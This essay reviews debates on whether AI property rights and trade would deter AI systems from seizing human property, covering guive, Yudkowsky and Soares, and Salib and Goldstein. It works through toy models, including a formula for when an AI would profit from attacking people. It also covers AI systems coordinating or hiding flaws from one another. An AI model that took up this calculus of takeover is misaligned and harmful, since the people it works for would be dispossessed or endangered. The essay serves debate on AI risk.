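The blogger guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks AI systems might leave people's property alone even if human labour became worthless. The other 49 American states could easily take everything Alaskans own, worth roughly $1 trillion, but every property owner in the country would then worry about being next. People would stop investing, and the loss could exceed what the other states had gained. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people, provided there were many of them and none could be sure of its own safety. Guive adds that companies would have a commercial reason to build AI systems that wanted to repay their training costs, though an AI could pay its debts and still be dangerous in other ways.

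A simple example shows when this fear would protect people. Suppose people and ten equally rich AI systems own everything in the world, and the AIs could divide the people's property equally among themselves at no cost. Each AI would then have some chance of being the next victim and losing everything. If people own 90% of the total, each AI starts with 1% and ends up with 10%, so it gains on average unless its chance of being the next victim is above 90%. That threshold falls to 50% if people own half, and to 1% if they own 1%. In this example people are safest when they own very little, but today they own practically everything.

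Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the idea in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen may not steal from his neighbours. They also expect AI systems to have ways of trusting one another that people lack, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a new AI to represent them both. One AI might also get far enough ahead to control everything, leaving nobody for it to fear, though they consider this hard to predict.

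Guive anticipated much of this reply. He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI dominates, if AIs coordinate far better than people can, or if they agree on property rights for AIs alone. But he gives only a 5–10% chance that AI software will improve itself explosively, and expects AI systems to join the economy gradually. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so inspecting another system's weights may not reveal what it plans to do. An AI helping to build a joint representative could hide a flaw in it. Large and small owners also coexist now, as Amazon does with an ice cream seller on a beach, whose stall it doesn't seize despite being far better organised.

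The ice cream seller, however, lives under the same law as Amazon, and people have often used law to protect insiders while robbing everyone else. White settlers in the American South held secure title to land from which the government had expelled the Cherokee, and traded confidently in enslaved people who could own nothing. Guive argues that the expulsions were costly because other tribes became less willing to trust American promises. That may be true, but the settlers did not conclude that they would lose their own farms. They all recognised the same line between insiders and outsiders, and AI systems could draw a similar line between machines and humans. Guive's best answer is that people and AI systems might work together in so many mixed companies and alliances that "AIs against humans" would never become the obvious division.

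### When people's property is worth more than their help

Trade protects a weaker party only if the weaker party's cooperation is worth more than what the stronger party could take by force. Salib and Goldstein's game obscures this because an attack yields a fixed 5,000 while the gains from trade keep growing. A conqueror that seized power stations and data centres would go on using them, so its gains would keep growing too.

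Let t be what an AI gains each year from trading with people, and r what their property would earn it each year if it took over. Let f be what it would lose each year because other AI systems trusted it less afterwards, and C the cost of the war. Over T years, attacking pays if

(r − t − f) × T > C.

Suppose t is 10, f is 5, r is 40 and C is 300. The AI breaks even on an attack after 12 years, so it will attack if it plans further ahead than that. If r is 12, it never breaks even. Whenever r is greater than t + f, patience makes war more likely, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's game it keeps the peace.

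Resistance can delay an AI's attack by raising C, but it prevents the attack for good only if it also keeps r low. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to ignore its losses from a war, and that people could destroy their own resources as they lost. Their proposal to cripple chip production is stronger than a plan to burn crops because it would do more to keep r low. The formula also leaves out the chance that the AI loses everything, which would restrain it further if that chance were substantial. Because of this risk and the gains from trade, Salib and Goldstein expect that rights would restrain moderately powerful AI systems.

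For now, t is very large because no AI could keep its hardware running without people. Automation will probably reduce t, and it could raise r as AI systems become able to use whatever people own. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect expect both t and f to be close to zero, while guive relies on f, and Salib and Goldstein rely on t. We will learn more about t as robots and AI systems take over more of the work of making chips and generating power. The value of f depends on how AI systems would treat one another after robbing people, which nobody can safely test in advance.
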